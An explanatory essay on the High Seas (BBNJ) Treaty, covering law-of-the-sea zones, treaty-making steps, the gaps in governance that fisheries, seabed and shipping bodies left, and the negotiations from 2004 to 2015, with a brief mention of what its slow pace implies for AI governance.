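# The High Seas Biodiversity Treaty: From Legal Gap to Entry into Force, and What Its Pace Implies for AI Governance

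## The law of the high seas and how a treaty comes into force

The Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction (BBNJ) Agreement, commonly called the High Seas Treaty, covers the conservation and sustainable use of marine life in the roughly two-thirds of the ocean that belongs to no state. Governments had recognised by 2004 that existing law left gaps in the protection of this life, and in November of that year the UN General Assembly set up a working group to study the matter. A conference of states adopted the text of a treaty on 19 June 2023, and it became binding law on 17 January 2026, a little over twenty-one years after the General Assembly's decision. The reasons it took so long matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because diplomats would probably have to use much the same procedures to agree on international rules for a technology that changes from year to year.

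### From the coast to the high seas

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the general legal framework for all uses of the ocean, divides the sea into zones that determine who may make rules where. Zone limits are measured from the baseline, normally the low-water line along the coast.

A foreign trawler leaving a harbour starts in waters where the coastal state has full authority and foreign ships have no right of passage. The same rules apply to all waters on the landward side of the baseline. Next comes the territorial sea, which is up to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) wide. The coastal state is sovereign here too, but foreign ships may pass through as long as their passage is "innocent", meaning that it does not disturb the peace, good order or security of that state. Fishing does not count as innocent, so the trawler may not fish on its way through. For another 12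 miles, in the contiguous zone, the coastal state may still act against the ship to enforce its customs, tax, immigration and sanitary laws.

The exclusive economic zone covers most of the distance between the coast and the high seas, extending at most 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) from the baseline. Only the coastal state may exploit the zone's natural resources or license others to do so. Foreign ships may sail through the zone and foreign states may lay cables and pipelines there, but foreign trawlers need the coastal state's permission to fish.

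A fishing ship past the 200-mile line is on the high seas and needs no coastal state's permission. Article 86 of UNCLOS defines the high seas as all parts of the sea outside the waters and zones of any state. With a few exceptions, such as piracy, only the state whose flag the ship flies may enforce the law on board. If that state has no rule on a certain kind of net, or has a rule but sends no inspectors, the nearest coastal government ordinarily cannot intervene.

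The seabed has its own boundaries. A coastal state has rights to the minerals of its continental shelf and to the creatures that live attached to it. The shelf extends to 200 miles, and further where the submerged land mass continues. The seabed, ocean floor and subsoil beyond national jurisdiction are called the Area. The high seas include only the water, so their limits do not always match those of the Area. A ship 250 miles out may be on the high seas but above a shelf whose oil belongs to a coastal state. Lawyers call the high seas and the Area together "areas beyond national jurisdiction", and the BBNJ Agreement covers both.

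Different principles govern the high seas and the seabed beneath them. Under the freedom of the high seas, any state's ships may sail, fish and do research without permission, and no state may claim sovereignty over the water. Under the common heritage of humankind ("mankind" in the older texts), which the General Assembly proclaimed for the deep seabed in 1970, the resources of the Area belong to all humanity. The United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area* bars anyone from appropriating them and requires the International Seabed Authority, which acts on humanity's behalf, to provide for a fair sharing of the economic benefits. Which principle should apply to the genes of deep-sea organisms later became a central dispute in the treaty talks.

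### UNCLOS and the agreements under it

UNCLOS (United Nations, 1982) has 320 articles, on subjects from piracy to the right of landlocked states to reach the sea, and one of its seventeen parts deals with the marine environment. On that subject it is a framework treaty, in which states accepted general duties and left most of the detail for later. The standard example is Article 192, a single sentence that obliges states to protect and preserve the marine environment. *Implementing Relevant UNCLOS Provisions* (Commonwealth Secretariat, 2026) points out that the article offers no guidance on how to do so, especially in areas beyond national jurisdiction. The convention also has no procedure for creating marine protected areas there.

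States did not simply amend the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, because its negotiators had made it very hard to amend. They wanted to stop later governments from undoing the compromises in it. The first UN conference on the law of the sea, in 1958, had produced four separate conventions, and governments ratified the ones they liked, which left different states under different rules. A second conference in 1960 tried to settle how far the territorial sea and fishing limits should reach, but a compromise from the United States and Canada fell one vote short of the necessary two-thirds majority. When a third conference opened in 1973, the participants resolved that states should not treat the new convention as a "basket of fruit from which one can pick only those one fancies". They negotiated it over nine years as a single package, in which a state that gave way on one subject gained on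 another.

States have therefore developed the convention through implementing agreements. An implementing agreement is a separate treaty, with its own parties, that fills in or adds to what UNCLOS provides. States concluded one on seabed mining in 1994 and another in 1995 on fish stocks that migrate or straddle the 200-mile line. The BBNJ Agreement is the third. The Commonwealth Secretariat describes the first two as filling gaps without amending the convention, but it also notes that the 1994 agreement altered the rules on seabed mining, so the distinction between adding and amending is less clear in practice. The drawback of this method is that each new agreement has to go through the whole treaty-making process and binds only the states that join it, not every party to UNCLOS.

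### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The process starts with a mandate, in which a competent body decides that talks should take place and what they should cover. Mandates can be weak or strong. The United Nations' history of the BBNJ Agreement lists three from the General Assembly. In 2004 the Assembly asked a working group to study the issues, in 2015 it decided that there should be a legally binding instrument, and in 2017 it convened a conference to write one. Delegates negotiated the wording of a treaty only under the 2017 mandate.

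Negotiation ends with adoption, when the conference fixes the treaty's text. Adoption does not bind any state, so a government can support the text and never sign or ratify the treaty.

The next step is signature. According to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Signature, Ratification and Implementation of the BBNJ Agreement at the National Level* (2025), any state could sign the High Seas Treaty at UN headquarters in New York between 20 September 2023 and 20 September 2025. The state's head of state, head of government or foreign minister could sign, as could anyone else with formal powers to do so. A signature announces that the state intends to join but sets no deadline for joining.

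The state gives its consent to be bound by ratification, which has a domestic half and an international half. At home, the government follows whatever its constitution prescribes, often a vote in parliament, and checks whether it needs new laws to carry out the treaty. It then deposits a signed document, the instrument of ratification, with the UN Secretary-General. A parliamentary vote without that deposit has no international effect. Some states use the words "acceptance" or "approval" for the same act, and a state that missed the period for signature can accede, which takes a single step and has the same result. ("Ratification" here stands for all of these.)

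States that join the treaty may not enter reservations, which exempt a state from particular provisions, unless the agreement expressly allows them. The Commonwealth Secretariat gives one permitted exception, which lets a state exclude genetic material that researchers collected before the treaty entered into force. A state may also declare how it understands a provision, but the declaration cannot remove the state's duty under that provision.

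The last step is entry into force, when the treaty becomes binding on its parties. Negotiators decide how many ratifications this requires. A higher threshold means the treaty binds more states when it takes effect, but it also delays the treaty for everyone, including the states that were ready first. The BBNJ Agreement required 60 ratifications, followed by a 120-day wait. It reached 60 on 19 September 2025, which set its entry into force for 17 January 2026.

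### What signatories and parties owe

On that January day the treaty had 83 parties and 145 signatories, according to *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*, a notice from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a research organisation that follows UN negotiations. So at least 62 signatories had not become parties.

States that have signed the agreement but not ratified it have a legal duty under a different treaty, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the general rules on how treaties work. Kritsiotis, in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*, quotes Article 18, under which a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified owes the same restraint while it waits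 for entry into force, provided that the wait is not unduly long. The Commonwealth Secretariat understates a signatory's position when it writes that the state takes on no legal obligations under the agreement and is "morally bound by its spirit", as its own briefing shows a few lines later.

This duty only forbids sabotaging the treaty. It requires no positive action, and a government can end it by announcing that it will not join.

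A party has more obligations than a signatory. If a research ship under a party's flag collects sponges from the deep seabed, the party must ensure that the treaty's Clearing-House Mechanism, a shared information platform, receives notice before the collection, after it, and again if anyone uses the material. A signatory has no such duty, and it would be hard to argue that a single expedition without notice defeats the purpose of the whole treaty. Parties must also assess the environmental impact of planned activities above certain thresholds, adopt the laws or administrative measures the treaty requires, and report on what they have done. They must also try to promote the treaty's objectives in other international bodies they belong to, such as those that regulate fishing.

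A state that has neither signed nor ratified the agreement has no obligations under it, though customary international law still applies to that state, as does UNCLOS if it is a party. This is the basic limit on using a treaty to close a legal gap, since sixty states can bring the treaty into force without any of the states whose ships or companies matter most.

### Consensus

The conference adopted the BBNJ Agreement by consensus, which in diplomatic usage means that no state formally objected. Article 161 of UNCLOS defines the term this way for voting in the council of the International Seabed Authority. In practice, the chair asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the text is adopted. A delegation can therefore let a text pass even if it dislikes much of it.

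The same rule lets a single delegation hold up all the others. If one objects, the chair cannot announce a decision and must suspend the matter, look for wording the objector can accept, and then check that the new wording has not lost another delegation's support. A delegation content with existing law loses little by objecting, because delay preserves that law. Often the threat of an objection is enough, and negotiators weaken a clause in advance to avoid one. The problem is worse when states have agreed to settle several subjects as a package, because an objection on one holds up the rest.

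Conferences often allow a vote if consensus fails, so one objector can usually delay a text but not block it for good. Delegates are slow to call a vote, with some reason, because a majority can adopt a treaty over a state's objection but cannot make that state ratify it. If that state has a large fishing fleet or most of the world's deep-sea laboratories, the treaty will not cover the conduct the majority wanted to regulate. A vote can also fail to produce a result, as it did in 1960, when the conference fell one vote short of the majority it needed. Seeking consensus is slow, but it lets states argue over some of their differences earlier, while the reluctant state is still at the negotiations.

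### What counts as a governance gap

A governance gap is a matter that no international body has both the mandate and the power to regulate. A body's mandate is the subject that states have entrusted to it, and its power is its ability to adopt measures that its members must follow. A body that may only study a problem and issue advice has a mandate but lacks this power, so it does not close the gap.

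For example, UNCLOS contains no provision on marine genetic resources, such as genetic material from deep-sea organisms, so a laboratory that collected them and kept the proceeds broke no rule on sharing. According to the Commonwealth Secretariat, the diplomats who negotiated the convention thought the deep seabed was a barren desert.

A different problem arises when a rule exists but nobody enforces it. If a regional fisheries body sets a catch limit and a member state lets its fleet exceed it, inspection or the will to punish is missing, and a new treaty may do little to help. The two problems can't be distinguished by the damage alone, since a depleted fish stock looks the same whether no one had the power to set a limit or everyone ignored one.

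Since UNCLOS took effect, Article 206 has required states to assess the environmental impact of activities likely to do serious harm. But states never agreed on a global procedure for these assessments, and the Commonwealth Secretariat judges that they have rarely used the article and have implemented it poorly. This is partly because governments neglected an existing duty, but it also seems to reflect a gap in the law, because no body was responsible for checking assessments of high-seas activities in general or had the power to demand them.

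There is early evidence that the law of the high seas had gaps, in addition to rules that were neglected. *The Agreement Under the U.N. Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2024), written by a member of the team that presided over the treaty conference, cites a July 2005 report by the UN Secretary-General and explains that UNCLOS and the other instruments did not specifically address all components of marine biodiversity, or all activities that affect biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, including their cumulative effects. Several bodies had powers over particular uses, such as seabed mining or the fishing of certain stocks, and the size of the gap depended on where their mandates ended.

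## Why no existing body protected high-seas biodiversity

A seamount is an underwater mountain, and cold-water corals often grow on its upper slopes. Suppose one rises to 800 metres below the surface from the floor of the Area, the seabed beyond every state's continental shelf. Four ships visit it in the same year. A trawler drags a weighted net over the summit to catch alfonsino, a deep-sea food fish. A mining company's vessel cuts samples from the cobalt-rich crust on the slopes. A cargo ship discharges waste as it passes overhead. The fourth ship is bioprospecting, which means its crew collects sponges and microbes whose genes or chemistry might yield a product. Before the BBNJ Agreement took effect, international bodies had rules for the first three ships, at least in part of the ocean, but none had rules for bioprospecting or was responsible for the seamount as a whole.

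### The general duties

UNCLOS covered the corals in principle. In addition to the broad duty in Article 192, Article 194(5) requires states to protect rare or fragile ecosystems, and a coral-covered seamount fits that description. But the convention does not mention biodiversity by name, and it set up no body to apply either article on the high seas. Druel, Rochette and colleagues (2013) counted 165 parties in *A long and winding road*, and each party decided for itself what the duty required of ships under its flag. A state that thought another had neglected the duty could bring a case before an international court or tribunal, but judges cannot manage a protected area or send out inspectors.

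The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) seems better suited to protecting corals. Nearly every state is a party, with the United States the main exception, and the parties meet regularly to take decisions. But under Article 4 (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2011), the convention covers components of biodiversity, such as species and ecosystems, only within each party's national jurisdiction. It also applies beyond national jurisdiction to processes and activities under a party's jurisdiction or control.

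The seamount's corals grew outside every party's jurisdiction, so the CBD did not require any party to put them in a protected area. A party did have duties over a trawler that flew its flag. Article 14 requires each party to have procedures for assessing the environmental impact of "its proposed projects" if these are likely to do significant harm to biodiversity. This duty holds only "as far as possible and as appropriate", and the government whose fleet profits from the fishing decides what is appropriate. Article 5 requires parties to cooperate in areas beyond national jurisdiction, with the same qualification.

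Article 22 restricts the CBD further. It generally leaves states' rights under existing treaties intact unless exercising them would seriously damage or threaten biodiversity. A separate paragraph on the sea, which contains no such exception, requires parties to carry out the convention consistently with states' rights and obligations under the law of the sea, including the freedom to fish on the high seas. The CBD's conference could describe the seamount as important and urge governments to protect it, but it could not order the trawler to leave.

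### The trawler

Regional fisheries management organisations (RFMOs) had direct power over fishing. Their members are mostly the region's coastal states and the states whose fleets fish there. Members decide how much their fleets may catch and by what methods, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the International Community Regulates Fisheries Across the Ocean* (2025) explains. RFMOs vary widely in size. Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly (2010), in *Failing the high seas*, counted 48 members in the commission for Atlantic tunas and two, Canada and the United States, in the one for Pacific halibut.

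An RFMO's measures bind its members. Article 8(4) of the 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement extends their reach by allowing only states that join the RFMO or agree to apply its measures to fish for the stocks those measures cover. But this rule binds only parties to the agreement and covers only migratory and straddling stocks. It excludes stocks that spend their whole lives on the high seas, as the alfonsino on a remote seamount may do. Druel and colleagues note that a 2006 review conference encouraged states to apply the agreement's principles to these stocks too, but this created no legal duty. If the trawler's flag state had joined neither the agreement nor the local RFMO, only the general duties of UNCLOS and the CBD applied.

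Some seamounts had no regional fisheries management organisation (RFMO) with power over bottom fishing. A map of all RFMOs shows almost all of the high seas covered, but it includes bodies that deal only with tuna, salmon or whales and do not manage bottom fisheries such as the one for alfonsino. *Demersal Fishing in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (Bell, Guijarro-Garcia and Kenny, 2019) identified ten regional bodies for bottom fishing. Seven of these could adopt binding measures on the high seas, and together they covered about 76 per cent of that area, leaving roughly a quarter where no regional body could order trawlers away from corals.

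Within the 76 per cent, an RFMO could close the seamount to fishing, which Bell and colleagues consider the most effective way to protect corals from nets. When they collected their data in mid-2018, the RFMOs for the southern Indian Ocean and the South Pacific had not closed any part of their areas. Another common measure is the encounter rule, under which a crew that hauls up more than a set amount of coral or sponge must report it and move a stated distance away. The rule takes effect only after the net has done the damage, and it relies on crew reports, which are often unreliable even with an independent observer on board.

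### The other three ships

The mining explorer came under the International Seabed Authority, whose members are the parties to UNCLOS. The Authority's regulations cover exploration for cobalt-rich crusts, and by 2013 the Authority had signed 17 exploration contracts for the Area, according to Druel and colleagues. Article 145 of UNCLOS also makes it responsible for protecting the marine environment from the harmful effects of activities in the Area. The Authority could therefore make the company study the corals and keep its equipment away from them. But UNCLOS defines the Area's "resources" as minerals and "activities" there as exploring for and extracting them, so the Authority could protect the corals only from mining and had no power over a trawler that damaged them.

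Of the four ships, the cargo ship probably did the least harm to the corals 800 metres down. It fell under the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, which has more than 170 member states. Greiber's *Existing Regulatory, Institutional and General Governance Gaps*, a paper from about 2014 for the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), describes the IMO's environmental mandate as pollution from ships and the dumping of waste, which it regulates through several conventions. The IMO could limit what the cargo ship discharged above the seamount if the flag state had joined the relevant convention and enforced it, but the IMO had no say over fishing or mining there.

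No international body regulated bioprospecting on the high seas. Greiber lists bioprospecting, scientific research, and the laying of cables and pipelines among the high-seas activities that lacked specific international rules on their conduct or their effects on marine life. The International Seabed Authority promotes and coordinates research in the Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, but it does not license bioprospectors to collect sponges there.

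The CBD's rules on access to genetic resources require consent from the country that provides the material, normally one where it occurs naturally. A sponge from this seamount had no country of origin, so there was no government to ask. The vessel's flag state could set its own rules, but a company that disliked them could charter a ship under another flag.

### The seamount as a whole

Regional seas conventions, which cover a region's marine environment, had the broadest mandates. Greiber found only four that reached beyond national jurisdiction: the Antarctic Treaty with its environmental protocol, the OSPAR Convention for the north-east Atlantic, the Barcelona Convention for the Mediterranean and the Noumea Convention for the South Pacific. None of them covered a seamount in the middle of the Indian Ocean, for example. These agreements bind only their members, so a distant fleet from another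 state could ignore a protected area they had set up. OSPAR's members, fifteen European governments and the European Union, also cannot use that convention to manage fishing. They leave that to the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, the RFMO for the same waters.

The north-east Atlantic therefore had more of the necessary bodies than most of the high seas, but even there their decisions could conflict. The fisheries commission has closed parts of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge to bottom fishing, and the OSPAR Convention covers the same ridge. If the Seabed Authority licensed mining inside one of the closures, a mining company could remove corals that trawlers had been kept out to protect. Bell and colleagues found no clear answer as to which organisation's decision would prevail, and no body that could mediate or rule on the conflict.

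Nobody assessed combined harm either. If the trawler broke a third of the corals and sediment from later mining would smother another third, the fisheries body would examine the damage from the nets and the Seabed Authority would examine the damage from the sediment. Each might reasonably conclude that the seamount could survive the damage it had examined. The seamount might not survive both, but no body was responsible for checking. Article 206 of UNCLOS did not solve this because it requires each state to assess only the activities under its own jurisdiction or control, and four ships may be registered in four different states. Lawyers had pointed to this problem early in the UN discussions. De la Fayette (2007) described the high seas as having controls for separate activities but no overarching legal regime.

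### How well the fisheries bodies did their own job

RFMOs were the main bodies with power over high-seas animals. Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly graded all 18 that existed in 2010, once on paper and once in practice. For the grade on paper, they scored each RFMO from 1 to 10 on 26 criteria from a report on best practice, using its founding texts, stock assessments and other published documents. The average was 57 per cent. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, which dates from 2004, scored highest, at 74 per cent. An RFMO that published nothing on a subject got a low score for it, so the grade partly measures openness.

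The grade in practice covered 48 fish stocks under 14 of the RFMOs. It assessed each stock against maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can support indefinitely. A stock earned three points if fishing pressure was low enough and the stock was large enough for that yield, one point if it met only one of these conditions, and none if it met neither. The average score was 49 per cent, and 32 of the 48 stocks were depleted or overfished. The Antarctic commission received the only perfect score, based on a single stock.

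Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly also found a correlation of 0.45 between the two grades, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They concluded that the grades were unconnected, which would mean that good rules on paper did not help the fish. Their figures don't quite support this, because with only 14 organisations a link of that strength could be real and still fail a test of statistical significance.

Mongabay's *Study finds more laggards than leaders among high seas fisheries managers* (2025) reports that a team led by Gabrielle Carmine of Georgetown University repeated the exercise on a larger scale. The team scored 16 RFMOs on 100 questions each, based on their policies at the end of 2021. The average score was 45.5 out of 100, and the western Pacific commission again came top, with 61.5. On average, 56 per cent of an RFMO's target stocks were overexploited or had collapsed as of 2018. Neither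 figure can be used to measure change since 2010, because the new study asked different questions and defined a stock in trouble differently.

The team again found no significant link between the overall score and the state of fish stocks. One explanation it offers is that RFMOs respond too slowly, so good policies take effect after stocks have already declined. Five of the 100 practices were associated with healthier stocks, including cutting the catch after overfishing and maintaining marine protected areas. But testing 100 practices at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about five such results by chance alone, so these associations need further study.

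These two evaluations mostly concern fish that RFMOs set out to manage. *High-Seas fish biodiversity is slipping through the governance net* (Ortuño Crespo et al., 2019) covers a wider range of species. It compares the 4,018 fish species recorded beyond national jurisdiction in an open database of marine observations with those in a global database of stock assessments, which estimate the condition of fish populations. Only 193 species, or 4.8 per cent, appeared in both. Even among migratory sharks, rays and their relatives, many of them threatened, only 9 of 153 species had an assessment, and none of the nine had a catch limit.

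The 4.8 per cent is the share of species that have been assessed, not the share that RFMOs manage. An RFMO can restrict the catch of a fish that nobody has formally assessed, and some assessments come from individual states. The figure may also overstate how much is known, since a species counts as assessed even if scientists have studied only one of its populations. The study does not show that fishing harms the other 95 per cent. Most are not known to be targets of any fishery, and almost a third of the 4,018 species appear in the observation database only once. So for most high-seas fish species, no one had the data to tell whether fishing was harming them.

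### What the fisheries bodies say in their defence

The RFMOs have seldom answered these evaluations in public. When Mongabay asked two of them about the 2025 scores, the head of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission declined to comment. The head of the southern Indian Ocean body pointed out that it became fully operational, with a scientific committee, only in 2016, but did not address its score of 44. Bell and colleagues also make allowance for its late start. By 2018 its scientists had already drawn up a list of possible closures, but its members had not yet had a chance to vote on them.

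A broader defence is that governments set up many of these organisations to manage a few valuable stocks and later asked them to look after whole ecosystems. *Follow the Leader*, a review of RFMO practice, observes that expectations of them have grown enormously. Ortuño Crespo et al. also concede that one thing critics want, full stock assessments for almost 4,000 more species, would cost too much. In the south-east Atlantic, where fishing is light, some argue instead that the closures are too strict on responsible, low-impact fisheries.

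Bell and colleagues also rate the RFMOs more favorably than the other evaluations do. They compared the measures taken by each of the ten bottom-fishing bodies with the protection its waters still needed, and concluded that most balanced fishing and conservation similarly. The comparison is partly circular, though, because a body's failure to take certain measures raised its need score. It is also purely relative, so the bodies could look balanced even if all ten performed poorly.

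The defence has some merit on scope, since an organisation with a mandate for tuna can hardly be blamed for ignoring coral. It is weaker for the depleted stocks, because the organisations were always responsible for keeping those fish abundant.

### The view that existing law was enough

Druel and colleagues report that in the UN discussions, the United States and some other developed countries preferred to implement the existing instruments better rather than adopt a new treaty. The European Union and the G77, the main group of developing countries, wanted one.

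The legal texts support the American position more than its critics tend to admit. Where no RFMO exists for a straddling or migratory stock, the 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement already requires the states concerned to set one up or make some other arrangement. It also requires them to assess the effects of fishing on other species in the same ecosystem, though according to Ortuño Crespo et al. the RFMOs never turned this duty into lists of species. The CBD and UNCLOS also require states to assess environmental impacts. If governments had carried out these duties, they would have closed many more coral-covered seamounts to trawlers without a new treaty. But if they neglected the duties because their fishing industries wanted them to, they could neglect a new treaty too. Carmine's team found that companies with an interest in the catch attend RFMO meetings as part of national delegations. Conservation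 groups usually attend as non-voting observers, and Greiber notes that in many RFMOs a single member can keep them out.

Greiber nevertheless argues that better implementation alone would not have been enough, and the seamount example suggests he is right. Under the existing rules, even a fisheries commission with a perfect record would have no authority over the mining explorer, the Seabed Authority would have none over the trawler, and no international body would have any over the bioprospecting vessel. However, the best-known evidence of failure, the two-thirds of stocks in trouble in 2010, mostly shows neglect by bodies that had the power to act. It is therefore weak evidence of a gap in the law, although campaigners for a treaty often used it that way.

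### Four kinds of gap

The failures that remain after setting neglect aside fall into four kinds, and they call for different remedies.

Bioprospecting is the clearest case of a missing mandate, because states had never given any body the power to regulate it. Only a new decision by states could fill the gap. The same problem existed on a regional scale in the quarter of the high seas where no body could set binding rules for bottom fishing, but states could have solved it by setting up more RFMOs under existing law.

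Existing rules do not bind every ship, because some states have not joined the agreements that set them. A trawler can fish outside an RFMO's rules if its flag state has joined neither the RFMO nor the Fish Stocks Agreement, and a distant fleet can ignore a regional protected area if its flag state is not party to the regional agreement. A new treaty would help only if it attracted states that had stayed outside the older agreements.

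A body with a single-sector mandate can regulate only one industry. A regional fisheries management organization (RFMO) could close a seamount to fishing, and the International Seabed Authority could close it to mining, but neither could close it to both. Governments could in theory have widened the mandates one by one, but that would have meant reopening several treaties with different members, and an RFMO is an unlikely place to regulate mining or genetic research.

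The lack of coordination is a separate problem that remains even where the existing bodies together hold all the necessary powers. On the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, a fishing closure and a mining ban would protect the corals from both industries, but no procedure obliged the two organisations to adopt them together or to assess the combined harm. The bodies could have addressed this themselves, and some RFMOs have signed agreements with other organisations, but Bell and colleagues call these arrangements largely piecemeal and find that they generally lack binding measures. A new treaty could supply the missing procedure, but states agreed early on that it must not undermine the existing bodies, so it would have to work alongside their separate mandates.

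## The talks from 2004 to 2023

### How the issue reached the General Assembly

Governments discussed the genes of deep-sea organisms under the CBD years before the UN General Assembly took up the subject. At a meeting in Jakarta in November 1995, the CBD's parties told its secretariat to study how the CBD and UNCLOS applied to genetic resources on the deep seabed. But the CBD was a poor forum for taking the subject further, because it had limited reach beyond national jurisdiction and the United States was not a party.

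The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *4th Meeting of the BBNJ Working Group* (2011) describes how the subject gradually reached the UN General Assembly. (IISD's Bulletin reports on each round of UN environmental talks.) In 2002 governments at the Johannesburg summit on sustainable development called for networks of marine protected areas by 2012 and included the high seas among the waters that needed care. The same year the General Assembly encouraged international organisations to look urgently at the risks to life on seamounts, and in December 2003 it extended the request to all threatened ecosystems beyond national jurisdiction. In February 2004 the CBD's parties recommended that the Assembly take measures against destructive practices in those waters. In June a UN consultative meeting spent a week on new uses of the oceans, and its topics included the biodiversity of the deep seabed.

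Unlike the fisheries bodies and the Seabed Authority, the Assembly could put trawling, mining and bioprospecting on one agenda, although its resolutions could not bind states. Stephen Mathias, a senior UN lawyer, later described it to delegates as the only global forum able to give guidance on all the issues at once.

### A group with power only to study

On 17 November 2004, in resolution 59/24, the Assembly set up a Working Group to study the conservation and sustainable use of marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction. Any member state could attend, and the group worked by consensus. It could exchange views and send recommendations to the Assembly, but it could not negotiate a treaty. It first met in February 2006, fifteen months after the Assembly created it. It held nine sessions through January 2015, totaling only 41 working days.

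The early sessions produced little. In 2006 delegates exchanged views, and the co-chairs summarised them. In 2008 the co-chairs drafted a list of issues the Assembly might consider sending back to the group. In 2010 the delegates agreed to recommend more information and guidance on impact assessments, a common method for choosing areas to protect, and "progress" in the discussions on genetic resources.

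Several disputes held the group back. Delegates never fully resolved whether the law of the high seas had gaps or whether states had failed to apply existing law. States that wanted new rules also disagreed about which to write first. The European Union wanted quick action on protected areas and impact assessments and was willing to settle the law on genetic resources later. The G77 held that the common heritage principle already applied to the living resources of the deep seabed, as it did to the minerals.

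The group's delegates in New York also thought it premature to discuss marine genes before the CBD's parties had finished drafting the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on sharing the benefits from genetic resources.

*Trying to redirect a glacier*, a University of Queensland essay by a marine scientist, gives another reason for the slow start. Large parts of the high seas had no fisheries organisation in 2003, but states were setting up new ones, and delegations waited to see whether these would be enough. By 2012 fisheries organisations covered most of the ocean, but the gaps outside fishing remained. The scientist joined the talks in 2015 and so did not witness the early years, but the account fits what some delegations argued at the time. In 2011, for example, Norway and Iceland still argued that regional bodies were the quickest way to make progress.

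### The package of 2011

The deadlock eased at the group's fourth session, held from 31 May to 3 June 2011. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin credits two developments for the change in mood. The CBD's parties had adopted the Nagoya Protocol in October 2010. The protocol did not apply beyond national jurisdiction, but delegates no longer had a reason to wait for it and could borrow from it. A group of developed and developing countries had also met informally with non-governmental organisations (NGOs) between sessions, which let them examine the issues in detail without negotiating.

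The European Union and the G77 had each supported a new implementing agreement in 2010, and in 2011 they agreed on what it should cover. The Europeans stopped asking for early action on conservation, accepted that work on genetic resources should move at the same speed, and supported rules on access to those resources. The G77 began to speak of "benefit-sharing" instead of relying only on common heritage, and backed protected areas and impact assessments. The European Union, the G77 and Mexico proposed that states negotiate four subjects as a whole: marine genetic resources and how to share the benefits from them; protected areas and other measures that apply to a particular part of the sea; assessments of environmental impact; and capacity-building for developing countries, including help in obtaining marine technology.

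Linking the subjects solved a problem of trust. A developing country without a research fleet had little to gain from a protected area in the middle of the ocean, but it could gain from a share in the proceeds of a drug that a foreign company had derived from a sponge there. If states had settled protected areas first, the Europeans would have had less reason to stay for the harder talks about genes. The Europeans, in turn, would have worried that a treaty on genes alone would leave developing countries with less reason to negotiate protected areas. With both subjects in a single agreement, neither side had to fear that the other would get what it wanted and leave. Capacity-building probably helped in a similar way, since poorer states could more easily accept a duty to assess environmental impacts if someone would train and equip their scientists.

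Despite the package, Japan, Russia, Iceland and the United States opposed a new agreement, and Canada thought it too early to negotiate one. The United States and Japan argued that the freedom of the high seas covered genetic resources, and that anyone could therefore collect them. The United States added that a new legal regime would impede research and development. Iceland wanted practical steps to carry out existing rules.

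The supporters far outnumbered these countries but had good reason to want them in the treaty. At a side event on the last day, delegates heard that ten countries, including the United States, Japan, Norway and Switzerland, accounted for 90 per cent of the patents related to marine genetic resources. If those countries stayed out of a treaty on sharing the proceeds, there would be little to share. The supporters could also apply some pressure. South Africa warned that if the General Assembly made no progress, states might extend the Nagoya Protocol to the high seas. That would have moved the talks to a forum where the United States had no vote because it was not a party to the CBD.

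By the last afternoon, the G77, the European Union and Mexico had given up their demand to start negotiations. They asked only for a mention of the "possible development" of an implementing agreement under UNCLOS, and the G77 said it could not accept less than the "mere possibility". The United States would accept a reference to a possible new agreement that built on UNCLOS, but not the words "implementation agreement", because it thought they prejudged the outcome. The delegates settled on the "possible development of a multilateral agreement under UNCLOS". They also dropped the term "single undertaking", which Canada and Iceland had questioned, and wrote that states would address the four subjects "together and as a whole". According to Save the Deep Sea (2011), a campaigners' blog, they reached the compromise 20 minutes before the interpreters had to finish for the day.

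The group had only recommended more study, including workshops, to identify gaps and consider whether to fill them by carrying out existing law better or by writing a new treaty. But the treaty that states adopted twelve years later had the same four subjects at its core.

### The deadline from Rio

The supporters soon tried to turn the package into a mandate to negotiate. At the May 2012 session, delegates argued over whether to recommend formal talks on a new agreement, mostly in meetings closed to observers. They could agree only to keep considering the package and to hold two workshops.

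A month later, at the UN Conference on Sustainable Development in Rio de Janeiro, known as Rio+20, heads of state and government set a deadline. They committed themselves to address the issue urgently and to take a decision "on the development of an international instrument" under UNCLOS before the end of the Assembly's sixty-ninth session, which closed in September 2015. The deadline ruled out discussing the question indefinitely, but states could have met it by deciding against a treaty, and they had not promised to finish a text by any date.

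In August 2013 the Working Group agreed to prepare for the decision by examining the scope, parameters and feasibility of a treaty. The Assembly allotted three more meetings of four days each (United Nations, 2015). At the two meetings in 2014, nearly ten years after the Assembly had set up the group, delegates discussed in detail for the first time how the parts of a treaty might work. For example, they compared creating a new body to monitor the use of genetic resources with widening the mandate of the International Seabed Authority. The United States asked whether a fish could count as a genetic resource, and who would have to share the benefits in the long chain from basic research to the sale of a product. Nobody could yet answer these questions.

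### Who opposed a treaty in 2015, and why

The group's last session opened in New York on 20 January 2015. By then Norway had become a supporter, and Iceland would accept a treaty as long as it left out fisheries. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *9th Meeting of the BBNJ Working Group* (2015) names five states that remained unconvinced: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States.

The American delegate said that nobody had yet made a persuasive case for a new agreement and that states already had tools to protect marine biodiversity. She called the 2011 package a "bare skeleton" and refused to convene a conference on that basis. Canada doubted that negotiations were the best way to get results quickly, a reasonable concern given how long the talks had already taken.

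Fishing was another concern. Russia wanted the treaty to exclude high-seas fisheries, and wanted states to agree on the legal gaps before negotiating anything. Japan and South Korea worried about the effect on existing organisations, several of which manage stocks that their fleets fish. Japan also suggested voluntary guidelines, arguing that more states would take part if nothing was binding. Some opponents thought the General Assembly could already do most of what a treaty would do, and that more elaborate institutions might drive away the states whose ships and companies mattered most.

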